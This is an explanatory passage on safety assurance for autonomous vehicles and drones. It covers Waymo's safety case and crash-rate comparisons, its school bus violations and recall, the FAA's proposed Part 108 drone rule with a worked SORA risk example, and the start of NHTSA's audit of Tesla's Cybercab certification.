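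Waymo maps its criteria for behavioural hazards along five dimensions to check for gaps. The right-hand column shows how each dimension applies to a car that illegally passes a stopped school bus.

| Dimension | What it distinguishes | Passing a school bus |
|---|---|---|
| Severity potential | How bad the harm could be | A child could die |
| Conflict role | Whether the car starts a conflict or responds to someone else's | The car starts it |
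| Behavioural capability | Obeying traffic law, avoiding conflicts, or avoiding collisions | Obeying traffic law |
| Functionality status | Whether everything is working | Everything is working |
| Level of aggregation | A single event, or a rate over many events | A single pass is already unacceptable |

An aggregate criterion might limit injury crashes per million miles, while an event-level criterion is used to judge whether the car behaved acceptably in a particular situation. Waymo uses both because, as Favarò and colleagues warn, aggregate measures alone can hide poor performance in single scenarios.

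Waymo also uses a method called the Case Credibility Assessment to judge whether the finished case is credible. Reviewers start from the top claim and ask whether each criterion and target is reasonable, and whether together they are enough to support the claim. They also start from the evidence and ask whether engineers produced it rigorously and whether it covers the right range of situations. Through monitoring and internal audits, they check that staff follow the case and keep it up to date. By asking about coverage, reviewers could have found that the invented trucking company's track tests didn't include flashing lights.

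Favarò and colleagues describe a method but give no results. They publish neither the safety case nor its targets, so outsiders can see what kinds of question Waymo asks but not how strict the targets are. In 2021 Waymo proposed that federal regulation should begin with developers certifying their own safety cases, which would leave developers to set their own targets.

### Crash rates

By the end of June 2026 Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver, mostly in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area and Los Angeles, with smaller totals in Austin and Atlanta. Waymo compares their crashes with those of all human-driven passenger vehicles in the same areas. The comparison leaves out freeways, takes the human crashes from police records, and gives more weight to the districts where Waymo's cars drive most. Waymo also raises the human injury figure, because an estimated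 32% of injury crashes are never reported to the police.

| Outcome | Waymo crashes | Expected from human drivers | Reduction | Approximate 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 3 | 58 | 95% | 85% to 99% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 80 | 437 | 82% | 77% to 85% |
| Any injury | 183 | 1,024 | 82% | 79% to 85% |
| Pedestrian injured | 7 | 93 | 93% | 85% to 97% |

Most of the counts in the table were calculated from the percentages and differences that Waymo publishes. Waymo plots its confidence intervals as error bars. The intervals in the table are estimates from the counts and treat the human rate as exactly known. Even at the pessimistic end of the interval, the reduction in serious crashes is large, although the estimate is based on only three serious crashes.

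The improvement varies by type of crash. Waymo had 15 injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections, compared with 404 expected for human drivers. It had 88 rear-end injury crashes, compared with 169 expected for human drivers, and these 88 made up nearly half of all its injury crashes.

The best independent check is *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body that American insurers fund. IIHS researchers read the crash reports that companies sent to NHTSA between 2021 and 2024, and kept only crashes that a reasonable person would have reported to the police. Waymo had 64 such crashes over about 50 million driverless miles. Per mile, it had 68% fewer of these crashes than human drivers and 81% fewer injury crashes. The comparison probably understates Waymo's advantage, because it includes every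 crash that Waymo should have reported but only those that people did report, and IIHS estimates that people fail to report about half of all crashes.

IIHS found that Waymo's crash rates were 76% lower in Phoenix, 35% lower in San Francisco and 4% higher in Austin, where the sample was small. It could calculate rates only for Waymo because no other company disclosed its mileage, so regulators cannot tell from federal data whether another robotaxi company is as safe.

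### Objections to the comparison

Waymo compares its cars with the average human driver. That average includes people who are drunk, exhausted or looking at a phone, and many people in older cars without automatic emergency braking. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) describes a study of 25.3 million miles by Waymo and the reinsurer Swiss Re. The study found 92% fewer bodily-injury insurance claims for Waymo than for the overall driving population, and 90% fewer than for drivers of recent models, so newer cars explain little of the gap. Nobody has a good crash rate for sober, attentive drivers, because nobody knows how many miles they drive.

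Time of day also matters because human crash rates are higher late at night, but Waymo has no hourly data on human mileage to adjust for it. Airbag crashes fell by as much as injury crashes did. Airbags go off whether or not anyone is aboard, so empty trips between customers, with nobody inside to injure, don't seem to explain the drop in injury crashes.

The cars drive only on urban roads that Waymo has already mapped (Quartz, 2026). The human drivers were in the same areas, so this does not make the comparison unfair, but it limits what the results can predict. None of Waymo's five areas gets much snow, and the results exclude freeways.

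None of these objections seems strong enough to overturn the main result, because an 82% reduction in injury crashes leaves a lot of room for error in the benchmark. A Waymo is very probably safer than an average human driver on the same streets.

### How many miles it takes to learn about deaths

Deaths are much rarer than injuries, so measuring their rate takes much more driving. If a fleet has a constant rate of *r* deaths per mile, its chance of having none in *N* miles is e^(−rN), which falls to 5% when *rN* is about 3. So if a fleet has driven *N* miles without a death, its operator can claim with 95% confidence that the rate is below about 3/*N* deaths per mile.

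*Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (2026) puts the American rate at about 1.34 deaths per 100 million miles in 2022, and between 1.1 and 1.4 since 2014. The number of miles without a death that a company needs is then:

- to show a rate below 1.34 per 100 million: 3 ÷ 1.34 × 100 million = 224 million miles
- to show a rate below 1.1 per 100 million: 273 million miles
- to show a rate 80% below either figure: 1.1 billion to 1.4 billion miles

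If Waymo's cars had been in no fatal crashes, 271.3 million miles would be about enough to show that they are no deadlier than average, but far too few to show that they prevent deaths as effectively as they prevent injuries. Waymo drove roughly 100 million miles in the first half of 2026, so at that pace it would need at least another four years to show that.

If there is a single death, the 3 in the formula becomes 4.7, and the first two figures rise to about 350 million and 430 million miles. Waymo counts fatal crashes within "serious injury or worse" and does not report them separately, because it says it has driven too little for a meaningful comparison. A proper comparison would also need a human death rate for the same city streets, since the national figure includes freeways and country roads.

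Serious injuries give some indirect evidence about deaths because many of the same mistakes cause both. But a fault that causes rare but usually fatal crashes could go unnoticed for a long time.

### Why new software weakens old evidence

The formula treats all the miles as one test of a single driver, but Waymo regularly changes the software, and a new version can contain a fault that the earlier miles could not have revealed.

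At Waymo's 2026 pace, a software version used for two months would cover about 34 million miles. If nobody died, the company could claim only that the version's rate was below 8.8 deaths per 100 million miles, which is more than six times the human rate in 2022. Injury crashes are more useful because they happen more often. Waymo would expect 23 over that distance at the fleet's usual rate, so an increase to 46 would stand out. Mileage data can therefore reveal a version that is much worse overall, but not one with a rare and deadly fault.

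Waymo replies that researchers routinely pool different versions of a safety technology, such as emergency braking from several manufacturers, and that most of its miles are recent because the fleet has grown. These are good reasons to use pooled data to judge whether Waymo has made the roads safer so far, but they give less assurance about the next software version. For assurance about new versions, Waymo relies on the tests each one must pass before release, and outsiders cannot see those tests or their results.

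### What TÜV SÜD audited

In November 2025 Waymo announced that TÜV SÜD had audited its safety case programme and its remote assistance programme. The audits took several months.

| | Safety case programme | Remote assistance programme |
|---|---|---|
| What the auditors examined | Policies for writing claims, finding evidence and managing the case | Training, and how staff carry out the work |
| How they checked practice | Interviews with Waymo staff | A visit of several days |
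| Benchmarks | An industry guide to assessing safety cases, and ISO 15026-2, a general standard for assurance cases | An industry guide to remote assistance |
| Result | Waymo followed all the guidance and met the standard | Waymo's policies and practices followed the guide |

Both guides came from the Automated Vehicle Safety Consortium, an industry group. UL 4600 is not among the benchmarks that Waymo names.

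The auditors did more than read manuals, so their work was much more thorough than Transport Canada's early reviews of the railway at Lac-Mégantic. But they audited how Waymo manages its safety case, and nothing in the announcement suggests that they judged whether its claims were true. Edge Case, by contrast, sampled some of Aurora's claims. Waymo does not report how often its remote assistance staff gave cars correct answers.

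### The school bus violations

Texas, like other states, requires drivers to stop for a school bus with flashing red lights or an extended stop arm, because children may be crossing the road. Waymo produced a new version of its software on 20 August 2025, and it was in wide use by mid-September.

NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which Waymo completed, explains the fault. Waymo had designed its cars to avoid holding up priority vehicles, including buses. The new version changed how the software predicted what other road users would do. After a car had correctly stopped for a school bus, the software could now classify the car as being in the way and make it drive on while the stop arm was still out. As with Cruise's pull-over, a feature meant to keep the car from obstructing others made it move when it should have stayed stopped.

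On 22 September a camera in Atlanta caught a Waymo car passing a bus that was unloading children, according to School Transportation News' *NHTSA Investigates Autonomous Waymo Rides After Illegal School Bus Passing*. Waymo dates the first known such event to the same day. NHTSA opened an investigation on 17 October after seeing media coverage. That month Waymo's engineers were looking into a rise in such events and found the cause. On 30 October a company safety committee ordered an urgent fix, and by 17 November every affected car had it.

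Three days later the Austin school district wrote to Waymo about 19 violations since the start of the school year, five of them in November after software updates. NPR's *Waymo will recall software after its self-driving cars passed stopped school buses* (2025) describes one case in which the car drove past while a student who had just crossed in front of it was still in the road. The district asked Waymo to stop operating while children were travelling to and from school. On 24 November NHTSA asked Waymo whether it had done so or planned to. The district said in December that Waymo had refused to stop, according to Republic World's *US Safety Board Opens Probe Into Waymo Robotaxis Passing Stopped School Buses* (2026).

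The district recorded another violation on 1 December (CBT News' *Waymo issues software recall after 19 illegal school-bus passings in Texas*). The next day Waymo's Safety Board considered how often human drivers illegally pass school buses and decided on a recall. Waymo filed the recall on 10 December for 3,067 vehicles, all of which already had the new software.

By late January 2026, Austin had counted 23 violations, and Atlanta's schools had counted nine since May 2025 (Blad, 2026, *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities*). Any Atlanta cases that came before the new software must have had some other cause. The NTSB opened its own investigation on 23 January.

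### The federal query of November 2026

On 6 November 2026 NHTSA opened a recall query, an inquiry into whether a recall worked, covering 2,895 Waymo vehicles. NHTSA stated that most of the incidents it had identified happened after 17 November 2025, when Waymo had finished installing the fix. The agency will examine whether the fix was adequate and what caused the later incidents.

Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026) points out that NHTSA kept the total number of incidents confidential. Without the total, it is easy to read too much into NHTSA's statement that most of the incidents came after the fix. The faulty software was in wide use for about two months before the fix, while the period afterwards included about nine months of school. If there had been 15 incidents before the fix and 25 after it, most would have come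 afterwards, but the monthly rate would have dropped from 7.5 to under 3. Waymo was also driving more miles by then. NHTSA's statement shows that the violations continued, but not whether the fix helped.

Waymo responded that it had made "significant improvements" and had received no citations since March 2026, according to Reuters' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*. The lack of citations is fairly good evidence of improvement in Austin, where the district's buses carry cameras that record drivers who pass them. It is weaker evidence elsewhere. In *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, Koopman notes that the reports from Atlanta depended on somebody happening to see the car. Waymo's cars record every bus they meet, so the company could publish the number of illegal passes per thousand encounters before and after each update.

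That figure would also settle whether Waymo's cars performed better around school buses than human drivers do. Waymo said in January that it was confident they did, while Koopman's rough estimate is that they were perhaps ten times worse. Waymo has not published enough data to show which is right.

### How a good average can hide a repeated violation

Waymo's crash rates stayed excellent throughout, which is consistent with its cars repeatedly passing school buses illegally. Waymo says its cars meet thousands of school buses a week. If they met 3,000 and illegally passed one in 1,000, they would commit 3 violations a week, or about 108 in a 36-week school year. If one in 10,000 illegal passes ended with the car hitting a child, such a crash would happen about once in 93 years, so crash statistics would not reveal the problem.

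The violations matter because Waymo could have kept nearly all the benefit of its service while avoiding school buses for an hour or two each morning and afternoon in Austin. Koopman lists other options, such as putting safety drivers in the cars or using online tracking software to steer clear of buses. A reader of his article asks whether a few bad edge cases are acceptable in exchange for many fewer deaths and injuries. They might be if Waymo had no way to avoid them. Any estimate of the risk from one illegal pass is also a guess, because it depends on the car detecting a child who steps out from behind the bus. The stop arm is there so that nobody has to rely on that detection.

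Koopman reports that only 2% of the human drivers caught by Austin's bus cameras reoffend. Waymo's violations recurred because every car with the August software had the same fault, and ticketing the company did not correct it. Austin's tickets are for $300, so 19 would total only $5,700. A human driver with that record would probably lose their licence. Koopman suggests a points system for driverless fleets that would force a company to stop operating, or to stay out of certain conditions, after repeated dangerous violations.

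### What the audits could have caught

TÜV SÜD's audits overlapped with the school bus fault, but the fault does not prove that the auditors made a mistake, because they checked whether Waymo had sound procedures for managing its safety case and followed them. Some of those procedures worked. Waymo's monitoring detected an event that had not led to a ticket, engineers noticed the rising rate, and the company updated the whole fleet's software within eight weeks of the first known event.

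Waymo's pre-release tests also missed the fault in the August software, and they passed a fix that did not stop the violations. An auditor can confirm that Waymo tests each version against its acceptance criteria without asking what those criteria require near a school bus. A technical assessor might have asked to see the school bus scenarios and checked how long each one lasted. The faulty cars typically slowed or stopped correctly and then moved off too early, so a test that ended once the car had stopped would have missed the fault. It is not publicly known whether Waymo's tests ended that early.

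Koopman wrote that if the behaviour was new, it undermined safety claims based on miles driven with earlier software. By Waymo's account, it was new. The audits have the same limitation. The auditors found that Waymo manages its safety case well, but that cannot show that the next version of the software should pass.

### The Santa Monica collision

On the morning of 23 January 2026, the day the NTSB opened its school bus investigation, a Waymo car hit a nine-year-old girl near a school in Santa Monica, California. According to the preliminary facts in NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026), the empty car had just dropped off a passenger in front of the school and was travelling at 17 mph. The girl got out of a car in a queue on the other side of the road and ran across between two vehicles. She had minor injuries and walked to the kerb.

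Waymo says its car braked to under 6 mph before hitting the child, and that in its model a fully attentive human would have hit her at about 14 mph. If so, the car reacted much better than a person would have. But the model takes the car's initial speed of 17 mph as given. In *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school* (2026), NHTSA asks whether the car was cautious enough, with children, a crossing guard and double-parked vehicles nearby.

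At 15 mph, the same braking would probably have stopped the car before it reached her. Braking distance grows with the square of speed, so the distance a car uses to slow from 17 to 6 mph is enough to stop it completely from about 16 mph (17² − 6² = 253, and the square root of 253 is 15.9). The limit at the point of impact was 25 mph, but a 15 mph school zone had ended only about 40 feet earlier. In Waymo's terms, the car did well at collision avoidance but perhaps less well at conflict avoidance.

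Waymo responded far better afterwards than Cruise did in 2023. The car stopped almost at once. A remote assistant called the emergency services and only later directed the car to the kerb.

### The remote assistant who answered "No"

Eleven days earlier, another Waymo remote assistant had made a mistake. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) again gives preliminary findings on the event. At about 7:55 a.m. on 12 January, a school bus in Austin stopped to pick up students. An empty Waymo car coming the other way was the first vehicle to stop for it. Four human drivers went past. The Waymo car sent remote assistance the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" An assistant in Novi, Michigan, answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms, followed by one more human driver.

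The software had acted correctly until it got a wrong answer from remote assistance, so this violation may have had a different cause from the fault in the August software, and correcting that fault would not have prevented it. The violation also happened about two months after Waymo announced that TÜV SÜD had approved its remote assistance. One error among a very large number of answers would not discredit that audit, but nobody outside Waymo knows how many errors there are.

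Waymo maintains that its assistants provide information but do not drive, and that the car does not rely solely on what they tell it. Koopman disputes this distinction in *Waymo Tap-Dances about Overseas Remote Drivers*, arguing that an assistant who tells a car the colour of a traffic light is doing part of the driving, even without a steering wheel. SAE's definition of the driving task partly supports this argument, because it includes recognising and classifying objects, and deciding whether a vehicle is a school bus with active signals is classification. However, the assistant could act only in response to a request from the car, so the car still had no trained operator in the full sense.

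Whatever the role is called, the assistant's competence affected the students' safety. Koopman reasonably asks what qualifications and licences remote assistants need and who is accountable for their answers, especially since Waymo has acknowledged that some work overseas. The assistant in this case was in the United States. An airline captain has to satisfy a government examiner, whereas Waymo trains and tests its own assistants. California has set standards for remote staff, but this event was in Texas.

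A useful test would mix recordings of real encounters into the assistants' ordinary work so that they could not tell which were tests. By the same formula for rare events, a team that gets 100 school bus recordings right has shown only that its error rate is below about 3%. To show a rate below 1 in 1,000, it would need about 3,000 recordings without a mistake. The recordings should have the same picture quality and time pressure as the real job, because an assistant who knows the law can still misread a blurred image of a flashing light.

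Waymo could also make a wrong answer less dangerous. A wrong "Yes" from an assistant makes the car wait a little longer than it needed to, while a wrong "No" may send it into the path of a child. The car could therefore stay put after one "Yes" but require two assistants to answer "No" independently before moving. If each were wrong once in 200 times, and their errors were unrelated, both would be wrong only once in 40,000. In practice the improvement would be smaller, because both assistants would be looking at the same image and their errors would often be related.

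## Drones flown without licensed pilots

The FAA has proposed letting drone companies train and test the people who oversee their flights, as Waymo does with its remote assistants. Currently, the pilot of a commercial drone in the United States normally needs an FAA certificate and must keep the aircraft in sight unless the agency grants a waiver. The proposed rule, Part 108, would let companies routinely fly drones beyond visual line of sight, and nobody involved would need a pilot certificate.

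The FAA published the proposal on 7 August 2025, about 11 months after the deadline Congress had set (FAA, 2025). Congress gave the agency 16 months from publication to issue a final rule. The White House began reviewing the final version on 10 July 2026 and was still reviewing it on 3 December, four days before the deadline, according to AVweb's *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule*. The Department of Transportation's chief of staff indicated that the final rule will be very close to the proposal, according to FedScoop's *DOT pushes back on drone industry calls for speedy rules*.

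### Company roles in place of the pilot

Part 108 would cover flights at or below 400 feet by drones weighing up to 1,320 pounds, including their load, but not drones that carry people. The company would be mainly responsible for safety. The FAA's *BVLOS Fact Sheet* describes two required roles. An operations supervisor would be responsible for the safety and security of all flights, and flight coordinators would oversee the aircraft and intervene if necessary.

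The company would decide whether its supervisor had enough training, experience or expertise. According to Pilot Institute's *Part 108 Explained*, a coordinator would need five hours of supervised experience on the same model of drone, and another five every 12 months to stay current. Coordinators could work up to 14 hours a day and 50 hours a week. The Transportation Security Administration would check their backgrounds, but no government examiner would test whether they understood weather, airspace or the drone.

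The FAA reasons that the pilot's role is shrinking as drones become more autonomous. Coordinators could oversee several drones at once, and the FAA would judge such proposals case by case. If one coordinator watched 20 drones, each would get about three minutes of attention an hour, so in practice the software would be operating them. Their design also limits how much a person can steer them by hand, which makes traditional flying skills less useful.

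Dropping the certificate requirement matters less for drone pilots than it would for airline captains, because the current drone certificate requires a written exam but no flight test. The bigger loss is that the qualification would no longer be independent of the employer. An airline captain who refuses a flight holds a licence that the airline did not grant and cannot take away. But the company that wants the drone to fly would grant the coordinator's qualification, and the FAA would have no certificate to suspend if the coordinator proved careless.

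### Permits and certificates

Companies would need a permit for lower-risk operations and a certificate for higher-risk ones. The limits depend on the kind of work. DLA Piper's *FAA proposes comprehensive UAS BVLOS regulatory framework* (2025) and Pilot Institute give these limits and requirements for package delivery:

| | Permit | Certificate |
|---|---|---|
| Weight of each drone | Up to 55 pounds | Up to 110 pounds |
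| Active drones | Up to 100 | Usually no fixed limit |
| Population density | Categories 1 to 3 | Categories 4 and 5 as well |
| Training | The company's own | A programme the FAA accepts |
| Safety management system (SMS) | Not required | Required |
| FAA review | Quicker | Thorough, with validation tests and closer oversight |

Category 4 applies within half a mile of a group of at least 100 people, and Category 5 within half a mile of at least 2,500. A crop-spraying company with a permit could use up to 10 drones, each weighing up to the full 1,320 pounds, but only in the least populated areas.

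A delivery company with 100 drones each making 20 deliveries a day would make 730,000 flights a year without needing a safety management system (SMS), while an airline with a single airliner must have one. Lighter rules are reasonable because a 55-pound drone can do far less damage than an airliner. But a fleet of that size would have many near misses, and an SMS would require the company to look for patterns in them.

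All operators would have to report their flight hours to the FAA every month, along with losses of control, unplanned landings and any damage above $500. The FAA could therefore calculate failure rates for every company, whereas IIHS could do so only for Waymo because robotaxi companies do not have to report how much they drive.

### Standards written by industry

Airliners need a type certificate, which the FAA issues after examining the design. The manufacturer of a Part 108 drone would instead submit a declaration of compliance, stating that the aircraft meets consensus standards the FAA has accepted.

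Bodies such as ASTM International and RTCA write standards of this kind. Their committees include manufacturers, operators, researchers and officials, who revise a draft until they broadly agree. The engineers who know most about drones therefore help write the standards, and a committee can usually update a standard faster than the FAA can change a regulation. But many members work for companies that will have to comply, and a large company can spare engineers for years of meetings more easily than a small one. A standard that suits an established manufacturer's design may keep out a newcomer with a different design. The Department of Transportation said it wanted to avoid protecting incumbents or locking the rule into today's technology.

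The FAA would first review the proposed means of compliance, meaning the standard and its accompanying tests, and could reject it. It would then accept or refuse each manufacturer's declaration, but this second check may be light. Drone makers already submit declarations for Remote ID, the signal that identifies a drone in flight, and the FAA's *AC 89-2* states that the agency "will rely on" them to ensure that the product complies.

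Suppose a standard requires a drone to stay stable in gusts of 30 knots. The FAA's engineers can judge whether 30 knots is enough and whether the test is realistic. The manufacturer then runs the test, keeps the results and declares that the drone passed. Part 108 would give the FAA access to the manufacturer's facilities and data on request, but a drone could enter service without anyone outside the company having seen the test results. This process is stricter than self-certification of cars, because the FAA must accept the declaration first, but much less strict than type approval.

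Software updates make a declaration harder to rely on. In May 2025, Bloomberg reported that two Amazon delivery drones had crashed minutes apart at a test site in Oregon in December 2024. Faulty sensor readings in the rain caused the software to register that the drones had landed, and it shut off their motors in mid-air. A software update had made the sensors more prone to such errors. A declaration based on tests of the earlier software would have been accurate but would have provided little information about the version that crashed.

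### Pilots' objections to the right-of-way rule

Drones must currently give way to all crewed aircraft. Under the proposed change explained in FAA's *Normalizing Unmanned Aircraft Systems Beyond Visual Line of Sight Operations* (2026), a Part 108 drone would still do so near airports, in the controlled airspace around busy airports, and over Category 5 areas. It would also give way everywhere to any aircraft broadcasting its position electronically. Elsewhere, a crewed aircraft not broadcasting its position would have to give way to the drone.

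More than half of the roughly 3,100 comments on the proposal discussed this change. The National Agricultural Aviation Association, which represents crop-spraying pilots, argued in *FAA Releases Proposed Rule for Drone BVLOS Operations* (2025) that many of the provisions "severely endanger low-altitude crewed aircraft". Groups representing private pilots and aviation workers also opposed the change. A pilot spraying a field at 150 mph covers 220 feet a second and may not see a small drone in time to avoid it, whatever the rule requires.

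Airline crews would seldom have to give way to drones, because airliners broadcast their positions and fly low mainly near airports. Their union, the Air Line Pilots Association, has long argued that people who fly commercial drones in shared airspace should meet standards like those for other commercial pilots. Much of a traditional pilot's training would be irrelevant to a coordinator who cannot steer the drone by hand, but knowledge of weather and other air traffic would still matter.

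Drone manufacturers object to a different part of the proposal, which would require drones flying over the most densely populated areas or in busy controlled airspace to detect aircraft that have no transmitters. They consider the detection equipment too expensive and unproven, and would prefer that more crewed aircraft carry transmitters. Owners of older aircraft reply that some of these aircraft cannot reasonably be fitted with transmitters, and that newcomers should pay for avoiding collisions. In January 2026 the FAA reopened comments for two weeks to ask about cheap portable transmitters, among other things.

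The pilots have the better argument on right of way, because requiring them to avoid drones they can barely see offers little protection. Transmitters would help, as the manufacturers say, but they can fail or be switched off, so a drone flying where crop-sprayers and helicopters are common should also be able to detect aircraft that aren't transmitting.

The industry argues more broadly that the waiver system prevents useful work. Pilot Institute gives the example of a pipeline operator that needs 20 waivers for its inspections. Companies can also point to their safety records. Zipline, which began by delivering blood in Rwanda, said in 2025 that its drones had flown more than 100 million miles without seriously injuring anyone. At 60 mph, that is about 1.7 million hours, which by the formula used earlier for Waymo supports a claim of fewer than about 1.8 deaths per million hours. This is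 a good record, but many of those flights were over thinly populated countryside and may not predict the risk over an American suburb.

### One delivery flight under SORA

Regulators in the European Union, Australia, Canada and elsewhere use the specific operations risk assessment (SORA), a method for working out how much proof a drone operation needs. The current version is JARUS's *Specific Operations Risk Assessment (SORA) Main Body* (2024). JARUS is an international group of aviation authorities, but an employee of Wing, the delivery company owned by Alphabet, co-led the main drafting team with a Swiss official, and the contributors included staff from Zipline, Amazon and the drone maker DJI.

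SORA has explicit targets, which JARUS chose to match the risk that crewed aviation poses to other people. A drone operation should cause fewer than one death on the ground per million flight hours. In mostly uncontrolled airspace, it should cause fewer than one mid-air collision per 10 million hours.

Suppose a company wants to deliver parcels over a suburb with 3,000 people per square kilometre. Its drone is 1.8 metres across, has a top speed of 30 metres per second and flies at 200 feet in uncontrolled airspace. The company first finds its ground risk class in a table. These are the columns for smaller drones, from CAA Norway's *Select intrinsic Ground Risk Class*:

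| People per square kilometre | Up to 1 m and 25 m/s | Up to 3 m and 35 m/s | Up to 8 m and 75 m/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| None except participants | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Under 5 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Under 50 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Under 500 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
| Under 5,000 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
| Under 50,000 | 6 | 7 | 8 |

The drone starts in ground risk class 6. The company may subtract one class because most people are indoors and the drone is too light to break through a roof. It subtracts another by fitting a parachute and providing test results that show the parachute works. The final class is 4.

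The arithmetic behind the classes starts with the area in which a crashing drone could kill someone. EASA's *Guidelines for the calculation of the critical area of Unmanned Aircrafts*, a draft from the EU's aviation regulator, gives a default of 80 square metres for drones of up to 3 metres. At 3,000 people per square kilometre, that area contains 0.24 people on average. If everyone in it died, the drone could lose control no more than once in 240,000 hours without exceeding the target. If sheltering and the parachute each cut the danger tenfold, the limit would be once in 2,400 hours.

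The next step is to assign an air risk class, from a for airspace where crewed aircraft are very unlikely to d for places such as busy airports. Low flights over a populated area in uncontrolled airspace start in class c. The ground and air risk classes together determine the specific assurance and integrity level (SAIL), from I to VI.

| Final ground risk class | Air risk a | Air risk b | Air risk c | Air risk d |
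|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 or lower | I | II | IV | VI |
| 3 | II | II | IV | VI |
| 4 | III | III | **IV** | VI |
| 5 | IV | IV | IV | VI |
| 6 | V | V | V | VI |
| 7 | VI | VI | VI | VI |

The delivery flight is at level IV. The parachute does not lower the level, because a flight in ground class 5 and air class c would also be at level IV. If the company can also show that crewed aircraft fly over the suburb as rarely as over open country, the air class drops to b and the level drops to III.

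The company must also show that the drone will not stray into neighbouring areas, such as a stadium. It then has to meet 17 safety objectives, including ones for the operator, the manufacturer, maintenance, crew training and procedures. It collects its evidence in a "comprehensive safety portfolio", which serves much the same purpose as a safety case. The main difference is that SORA supplies most of the argument, so the company does not have to invent its own claims. This helps a small company, but a hazard that the method leaves out could easily be missing from every portfolio.

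### Declaration, evidence and validation

The assurance level determines how well the company must meet each objective and how convincingly it must prove it. For crew training, the three degrees of proof are roughly:

- **Low:** the company declares that it has trained its crew and keeps the records.
- **Medium:** it also provides evidence, such as the training syllabus.
- **High:** a competent third party approves the syllabus and checks what the crew can do.

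If a company trains its crew to a high standard but only declares that it has done so, its training counts as low, because a better system cannot make up for weak proof. According to a 2023 EASA presentation, the third-party assessor may be the aviation authority itself or an organisation that the authority designates. Such an assessor is more independent than Edge Case was when Aurora hired it.

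The difference between levels III and IV shows how the demands increase:

| Safety objective | Level III | Level IV |
|---|---|---|
| The operator is competent | Medium | High |
| The manufacturer is competent | Low | Medium |
| The crew is trained | Medium | Medium |
| The drone can withstand bad weather | Medium | High |

JARUS designed SORA for every degree of automation, and the method does not require a pilot's licence, although national rules may. Training is one of 17 objectives. A company at level IV can prove its crew's training with its own documents, and an outside party has to test the crew only at levels V and VI.

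Matching proof to risk makes sense because inspectors have limited time, and a fleet flying over a city needs more of it than a farmer's drone. The proposed American system has the same purpose but only two main tiers, and it sorts companies by a few measures such as weight and fleet size. These are hard to dispute because an inspector can count and weigh the drones. SORA accounts for more differences between operations, but it gives operators more to dispute.

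### When the classification is wrong

The company in the example does the first classification itself. The authority reviews it, but an official may struggle to spot a favourable assumption about a suburb the company has studied for months.

This could happen with population density. Suppose the company uses a map with one-kilometre squares, and one square contains 4,000 people. That is under the 5,000 limit, so the drone starts in class 6. But half the square is a lake, and everyone lives in the other half, at 8,000 per square kilometre. A finer map would put the drone in class 7. With the same two deductions and air class b, the operation would then be at level IV instead of III, and a third party would have to confirm that the operator was competent. JARUS suggests suitable map resolutions, but in *SORA 2.5 and the population density problem*, Cernan, Denele and Markert still see a problem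 with how the current version handles density.

The company may also challenge the default crash area, which EASA acknowledges may be too conservative for some drones. A lower figure may well be correct, but a company has more reason to look for errors that overstate the danger of its operation than for errors that understate it. Boeing had a similar incentive when it rated an MCAS failure as "major".

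A regulator can also choose the wrong measure of risk. Part 108 would use population density to help decide which drones must detect aircraft without transmitters. *Beyond Line of Sight*, by Matt Pearl and Kuhu Badgi of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a think tank, points out that density helps to predict harm on the ground but is a poor guide to the chance of a collision in the air. Crop-spraying aircraft work over fields, where few people live. Even if the company had classified everything honestly, a drone there could be subject to the lightest requirements although low-flying aircraft are common.

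SORA's target is a rate per flight hour, so it does not become stricter as a company's fleet grows. A fleet of 1,000 drones flying five hours a day would log about 1.8 million hours a year and could kill nearly two people annually while meeting the target. Part 108 handles fleet growth better by requiring a certificate, and therefore an SMS, once a delivery company has more than 100 active drones. But a faulty update that reaches every drone overnight can cause many crashes at once, even in a smaller fleet.

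Authorities could reduce these problems by working out the classification independently for every applicant, including those who claim to be low-risk. This would take much less time than examining all the evidence, because the class depends on a few inputs: the drone's size and speed, a population map and records of local air traffic.

They could then compare the result with experience. Level IV corresponds to no more than about one loss of control per 10,000 flight hours. A fleet of 100 drones flying five hours a day would log 182,500 hours a year, so it should lose control of a drone no more than about 18 times. If it reported 60, the regulator would know within a year that the company's evidence was wrong, probably before anyone died. Regulators could make this check using the flight hours and reports that Part 108 would provide and the rate already in SORA.

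## The Tesla Cybercab and self-certification in the United States

Under the proposed drone rule, the FAA would have to accept a manufacturer's declaration before its drones could enter service, but American car makers can certify their own vehicles without anyone's acceptance. Tesla certified that the Cybercab, a two-seat robotaxi with no steering wheel, pedals or mirrors, met all applicable federal safety standards. On 3 September 2026 Tesla began charging for rides in Austin, Texas, and within hours NHTSA opened an audit of how Tesla had certified the vehicle.

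### What a car maker certifies

The Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards cover equipment such as brakes, lights, mirrors and airbags. A company may not certify its vehicle if, exercising reasonable care, it has reason to know that the certificate is false or misleading in an important way.

None of the standards tests how well an automated driving system (ADS) drives. Tesla's older robotaxi, the Model Y, runs on related software, and only some of the cars have a human backup driver. The Model Y's compliance with the brake standard is not in question because it has a brake pedal, even when nobody is in the driver's seat.

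This gap exists partly because federal law requires the standards to be objective. A manufacturer that certifies its own car has to know before selling it whether it passes, and NHTSA has to get the same result when it repeats the test. A maximum stopping distance can be tested this way, but a requirement to drive cautiously near children can't.

### The Cybercab audit

NHTSA's *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification* (2026), the document that opened audit AQ26002, covers an estimated 1,000 vehicles. A week later the agency followed it with a Special Order, a legal demand containing 21 requests that Tesla had to answer under oath. Primary Ignition's *Tesla Cybercab NHTSA Probe Escalates to Sworn Affidavit Demand* (2026) lists the standards in question, including these:

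| Standard | Requirement at issue | Difficulty for the Cybercab |
|---|---|---|
| 102 | A display of the selected gear | Nobody is driving, so nobody needs to read it |
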